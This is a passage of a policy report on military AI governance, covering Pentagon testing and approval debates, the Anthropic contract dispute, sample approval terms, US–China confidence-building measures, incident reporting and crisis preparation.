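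Outsiders have little chance to fill the gap. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish an inventory of its AI. The Pentagon's policies also did not require officials to record lessons from buying AI, so one command could repeat another's mistake without knowing it.

### Where the two sides disagree

Those who want faster approval see military AI as a race. The strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what its users intend. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers such as testing are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". On this view, slow approval leaves troops with older software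 than their enemy has, whereas operators would find faults sooner than a test office and developers could correct them within days. NSPM-11 adds that AI can make strikes more precise, in which case delay also leads to more civilian deaths.

Supporters of stronger approval accept much of this. Kane and Chaudhry think many old barriers should have been removed long ago. But they object that rushing evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then work around it. The Pentagon likewise argued in earlier guidance that responsible AI would speed adoption by giving troops a reason to trust the software.

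Both sides want rapid adoption and some testing, but they disagree about whether deployment should wait for the tests. Suppose a test takes four weeks, and each week without the tool does 2 points of harm. There is a 10% chance that the test will reveal a fault that would have done 50 points of harm. Waiting does 8 points of harm and prevents an average of 5, so the commander should skip the test. If the tool recommends strikes near a rival's nuclear forces, the same fault might do 500 points of harm. The test then prevents an average of 50, and the commander should clearly wait. But in a losing war, each week without the tool might do 20 points of harm, or 80 in all. That is more than the 50 the test prevents, so the commander should again skip it.

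Much of the dispute comes from people imagining different tools and circumstances. In the last case, the commander could also use the tool at once but keep it away from the rival's nuclear forces, which is better than waiting or using it everywhere.

A deeper disagreement is about what operators can learn from using a tool. If a resupply planner sends too few shells, gunners will report the shortage the next day. A tool that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis might go years without making an error that anyone could recognise. The argument for learning in the field is therefore strong for the planner and very weak for the crisis adviser, but the strategy does not distinguish between such cases. Its unclassified text uses "escalate" only to mean referring bureaucratic problems to a more senior official.

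### Who decides how much error is acceptable

A risk threshold is the level of harm a society will tolerate from a technology. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West trace today's thresholds for defence systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear safety, and argue that governments have agreed on nothing comparable for AI. Meanwhile, AI companies and safety organisations have set their own looser standards and justified them by pointing to an arms race. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet established safety standards and the public to have a say in how much harm is acceptable.

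The older precedents are persuasive about who should decide, but their thresholds are harder to apply. It takes about 300,000 trials without a serious error to show that a tool makes one less than once in 100,000 recommendations. Under the traditional approach, an agency that can't produce that evidence would keep the tool out of the role.

The Pentagon could adapt its existing system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which rates each hazard by severity and probability. A programme manager can accept a low risk, but only a service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. The severity scale covers deaths, injuries, environmental damage and financial loss. To use it for decision support, officials would need to add another government's likely response. Otherwise, a strike on an unstaffed radar site that alarms a nuclear power would rate as minor.

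The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is partly about whether a supplier can set limits too. The January strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. NSPM-11 went further, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in October the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to that decision.

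The government has good reason not to let a company switch off a tool during a battle, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But a company may know its model is unreliable for a certain task. The Pentagon could require companies to disclose such limits without giving them a veto, and treat each disclosure as a test finding that an official must answer in writing.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, after the dispute began, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluation. This makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company but gives it more models to test. If each of the eight companies released three new models a year, testers would receive one about every 15 days.

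### What a workable approval contains

An approval should be specific enough for someone to notice when staff have broken its terms. The table gives three examples, with invented figures.

| | Resupply planner | Targeting tool | Adviser to leaders in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | Low | High | Highest |
| Accountable official | Logistics commander | Regional commander | Defense secretary |
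| Tolerance for error | 1 plan in 20 needs correction | 1 serious error in 1,000 recommendations, after review | None that tests can establish |
| Limits on use | Staff confirm each shipment | One region; no sites near a neutral country | Background research only; no ranking of options |
| Monitoring | Weekly comparison with actual stocks | Independent check of 100 random recommendations a day | Review of every use |
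| Condition for withdrawal | More than 1 plan in 10 wrong for a month | 8 serious errors found in 30 days, or any approval of a protected site | Any advice that goes beyond background research |

The risk tier should depend on the worst plausible result and whether anyone could undo it. The underlying technology is a poor guide to risk because the same language model could run all three tools. A tool should also change tiers when its use changes. For example, the resupply planner needs a new approval if staff start asking it which bridges to bomb.

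The accountable official should be able to refuse without missing a deadline of their own, which rules out the manager who has promised to deliver the tool. Having to sign for a specific error tolerance also makes the official think harder about what it permits. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the targeting tool's tolerance allows about one serious error a day to get past reviewers. An official unwilling to sign for that will have to demand a better tool, fewer recommendations or more review.

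Britain has gone further than the United States in applying one set of rules to all its military AI. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers decision support as well as weapons. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need more senior approval. But it is ministry policy rather than law, so ministers could change it as easily as the Pentagon can change a directive. Outsiders can't judge whether it works without knowing how many projects those officers have rejected or altered.

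The condition for withdrawal must allow for chance, because even a sound tool will have unlucky months. Checking 100 recommendations a day produces a sample of 3,000 in 30 days. If the targeting tool's error rate is exactly at its tolerance, checkers will find an average of 3 serious errors a month and will reach the limit of 8 in only about 1% of months. If the error rate has tripled, they will find an average of 9 and reach the limit in about 68% of months. Lowering the limit to 6 would catch the worse tool in 88% of months, but it would also suspend the acceptable one in about 8%.

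Commanders will ignore even a well-chosen limit on a tool if they have nothing to use in its place. The approval should therefore specify a fallback, such as the previous version or a team that still builds target files by hand, and staff should practise switching to it. The official who signed the approval should not be the only person able to suspend the tool, because suspending it means admitting that the approval may have been a mistake. A duty officer could suspend it for 24 hours, after which the official would have to justify in writing any decision to turn it back on.

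## What governments can agree and prepare in advance

Even after testing a warning tool for years, a government cannot control how a rival interprets the tool's first serious mistake. Governments have long reduced this danger through confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and declared rules, which make one government's conduct easier for another to understand. Unlike arms control, these measures usually let each side keep its weapons. In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted several Cold War measures to military AI and listed the drawbacks of each.

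### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped into each other, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening moves. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two governments signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1972, according to FAS.

Under the agreement, crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals, and the two sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

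Nearly all of these duties concern things a captain can see. If a Soviet destroyer cut through an American formation, the Americans could photograph it and complain without knowing its captain's orders.

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but nobody can say how much of the decline is due to the agreement, because US-Soviet relations had changed in other ways too. Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The negotiations took just two nine-day sessions, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to the naval staffs who ran them as a practical discussion away from politics.

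Later agreements elsewhere have done less well. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. One likely reason is that China objects to American surveillance near its coast however safely the crews behave. India and China's border agreements did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but troops on both sides generally kept to a rule against using firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced deaths.

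### Rules about visible conduct

Horowitz and Scharre suggest an agreement for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles similar to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. A rival could check compliance by watching whether a drone keeps its distance, even though it can't inspect the drone's software. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese army also cited the 1972 agreement in 2020, when he called for confidence-building measures on military AI.

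The best rules are those a government would hurt itself by breaking. For example, each side could declare that its drone ships will fire only if fired on first. Neither side would then have to fear a drone it left alone, but attacking one would start a fight. Governments stop following such rules when they gain too much by breaking them. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare limited attacks on merchant ships. Submarines could follow those laws only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so governments abandoned the limits.

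Two of the other proposals look weaker. Militaries could mark drones with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, but the markings can be false, and many machines switch between levels of autonomy. Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the most dangerous areas are often disputed, and a government may worry that staying out would weaken its claim.

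A rival cannot see decision support software at work, only what people do after reading its output, but rules about that conduct can still help. In the earlier example, software labelled a survey ship a minelayer, and the navy jammed the ship's radio. If the two states had agreed that a navy must hail a ship and wait ten minutes before jamming it, the crew could have identified themselves, whether the mistake came from the software, an officer or an old chart. The ship's state could check compliance by asking the crew what they heard. The drawback is that the navy would also have to wait ten minutes before jamming a real minelayer.

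### Hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets leaders explain themselves quickly, but an attacker could give the same explanation, as in the jamming example.

Suppose the second state thinks it equally likely that the navy jammed its ship by mistake or on purpose. A government that had made a mistake would call to explain 90% of the time, but an attacker would make the same call 60% of the time to stall. After a call, the second state should put the chance of a mistake at only 60%. Now suppose it instead watches whether the jamming stops within ten minutes, which would happen after 90% of mistakes but only 10% of deliberate attacks. If the jamming stops, it should put the chance of a mistake at 90%. A call therefore works best when it announces something the other side can check.

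A hotline also helps only if people use it. India and Pakistan have one meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately, but did not retaliate. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

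AI creates a further problem because it can now imitate a leader's voice. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl proposes that the United States and China promise never to use AI to fake official communications and agree on ways to verify text and voices. For instance, they could meet in person to exchange codes that officers would use at the start of each call.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements of the channel from the White House and China's State Council. The announcements do not define an incident, which matters because different officials may deal with a stolen AI model and a jammed ship.

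### Notice of tests and exercises

Kahl also wants each side to announce peacetime exercises that involve AI, such as drone swarms, and to share afterwards what it learned about safety. Suppose a neighbour holds 40 exercises a year that could look like preparations for war. If it announces 36 of them, analysts have only four unannounced exercises to explain and can spend much longer on each.

Announcing a military exercise gives other governments' analysts something to compare with what they see. If a government announced 12 ships for five days and satellites show 30 ships on the seventh day, analysts have good reason to ask why. An announcement does not prove that an exercise is harmless, since a government could disguise an attack as an exercise. Satellites also cannot show whether AI is directing the ships, so other governments would have to trust what the announcement says about AI.

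### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the statement is valuable partly because it showed that major powers could agree on this subject. The commitment rules out a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders. It does not prohibit AI in early-warning systems, so a president could still order a launch because of a false alarm from AI.

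Horowitz and Scharre point out that some governments might want a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically if a first strike kills their leaders. A leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. A government that fears losing its leaders this way might refuse to sign a promise that rules out a dead hand, or sign and cheat. They think such cheating would do fairly little harm, because most states would sign only if the promise matched what they already did. For the same reason, the promise would change little at first. Its main value is to reassure rivals and to make a later change of policy more awkward.

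Follow-up was slow. China raised AI when Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but in May 2026 CNAS (2026) reported that no further talks had taken place and recommended that experts from both governments discuss AI in nuclear operations. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that the leaders agreed to an official dialogue on AI in Beijing that month.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they reportedly reached an understanding that covered more than nuclear weapons. The public account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version could exclude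 most decisions about individual targets, and an officer who approves a target every 30 seconds would satisfy either one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Why outsiders cannot check human control

An inspector visiting a rival's headquarters would see an officer at a screen but could not tell whether that officer usually has ten minutes or 30 seconds for each recommendation, because the hosts could change the staffing and settings as soon as the visit ended. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao argues that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, since in many systems the human's role is little more than a formality.

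Evidence that a government releases to reassure others about its military AI could also help an enemy. Suppose a navy releases a log to prove that its officers reject 12% of the software's recommendations. A rival could learn from the log which objects the software tends to misidentify, and make decoys that resemble them. Kahl warns that the transparency needed to build confidence may expose such weaknesses, or seem to, and so discourage governments from cooperating.

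An article in Lawfare argues that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules to cite against the liar. This is a reason for governments to agree on rules even if nobody can fully verify compliance, because evidence of a violation may emerge later from a crash, a leak or an investigation.

Governments can also exchange methods instead of results. The United States already encourages other countries to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, but does not publish its own reviews of particular weapons. It could likewise explain that it tests every warning tool with snow, decoys and missing data, but keep the scores secret. Kahl suggests exchanging principles and documents about testing processes, but not code. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour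 a modest exchange of technical practices over a negotiated deal. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because a US–China meeting in Geneva stalled in 2024.

A rival can lie about its methods too, and a list of tests reveals some of what a government fears. Horowitz and Scharre raise the more basic objection that a rival who learns to test properly will have more effective weapons. Whether the added safety justifies this depends on the software. The United States and China are each safer if the other's missile warning system raises fewer false alarms. Neither benefits so clearly from better targeting by the other. Talks about testing could therefore start with early warning systems.

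### Shared terms and incident reports

Incident reports are useful because many faults are too rare for one user to notice. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of appearing in any one country's headquarters each year. If ten allied countries use the same software independently, the chance that at least one will see the fault within a year is about 65%. The others benefit only if a country that sees it tells them.

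Rivals are unlikely to share so much, but they could at least agree on terms. Kahl proposes a common list of failures and incidents, with definitions that separate intentional acts from accidental or unauthorised ones. An officer who reported an "accidental disruption" over a hotline would then not have to explain the phrase through an interpreter, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe the report. Sun adds that militaries should record cases in which a system's decision differs greatly from what they expected, even if they can't explain it.

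Most existing rules on reporting AI incidents are civilian. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, that New York gives them about 72 hours to do so, and that Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting. It suggests 72 hours as a common standard and proposes counting model theft, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant loss of control as critical incidents.

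These rules would need changes for military use. If a targeting tool listed a school as a barracks because of an old record, the error might not count as a critical incident under that definition, since the software would have done what its designers intended. Seventy-two hours may be enough to begin finding the cause of a failure, but a rival that has just lost contact with a ship may decide what to do within an hour. Militaries need to warn the other side immediately and provide a fuller report later.

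### Who has agreed to what

Wider agreements on AI have many supporters but weak duties.

| Agreement | Support | Main duties | Absences and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the United States | Test systems, train users and be able to switch systems off | China and Russia |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | 165 votes in favour | Apply international law to military AI; give the UN their views | Russia and North Korea voted against |
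| REAIM summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | 20 principles, including human responsibility and clear chains of command | The United States and China |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list | Develop common evaluations; share information on serious incidents | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in 2023. Garcia notes that neither the Political Declaration nor the REAIM principles have any means of enforcement, and that confidence-building measures for military AI remain underdeveloped. Separate UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have continued since 2017 without a binding agreement. These talks operate by consensus, and participants still disagree about how the laws of war apply to decision support.

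The Paris Call covers the most advanced AI models in general and does not mention military decision support. Companies that develop these models promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, which could help a military customer. The commitment to share information about incidents is vaguer. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement.

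Published versions of the joint declaration differ in their signatories and aims. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Verification is among the urgent aims in the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian text.

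In a crisis between the United States and China, these declarations would probably matter less than the bilateral channel and the two leaders' statements. Before a crisis, they could still give officials in many countries a reason to ask for money and staff to test their own systems.

### Preparing for when prevention fails

A government can prepare for its own mistakes without a rival's consent. FAS recommends crisis communication protocols as part of resilience, but warns that governments should not use resilience as an excuse to ignore risks they could prevent.

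Staff first need to be able to work without the software. If Maven really lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, a headquarters that produces 1,000 recommendations a day with it would produce roughly ten without it. The ratio is crude, but it shows why a fallback plan must specify which recommendations come first and what commanders will stop doing.

Governments also need independent ways to confirm an alarm. For each type of alarm, officials can list sources that don't rely on the same sensors, suppliers or model, and the people who can reach those sources if the main network fails. During NORAD's false alarm in 1979, officers checked the satellites and radars and found that none had detected a launch. Governments should regularly test that they can still reach these sources, preferably with the main system switched off.

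Staff also need practice in cancelling orders. Suppose they discover that an approved target is a school. They need 6 minutes to reach the commander, 4 to issue a cancellation and 15 to get confirmation from every unit, 25 minutes in all. If the units normally fire 20 minutes after approval, the cancellation may arrive too late even if staff discover the error immediately. A drill would reveal this delay, and the headquarters could shorten the process or require a final check before firing. Horowitz and Scharre add that nobody can recall an autonomous vehicle that has lost contact with its operators, so its orders should expire after a set time.

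Finally, the government has to notify the other side, and officials can draft most of the message in advance. The message should state what happened, that it was unintended, what the government has stopped and what the other side will see next. It need not explain how the software failed, because investigators will rarely know in the first hour and an enemy could exploit the information. A duty officer should have authority to send a short first message without waiting for a full investigation.

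Early disclosure is risky because the first account may be wrong, and a government that has to correct it may look dishonest. Leaders may also fear that admitting a mistake will humiliate them or lead to demands for compensation. A private message limited to confirmed facts reduces these risks. Silence is also risky, because the rival will supply its own explanation.

Governments could rehearse all this together in joint crisis simulations, as Sun proposes. If a rival refuses, a government can practise alone, with one team seeing only what the rival would see. The exercise should include a round in which nobody answers the hotline, so that players have to show their intentions through actions such as turning their patrol boats around.
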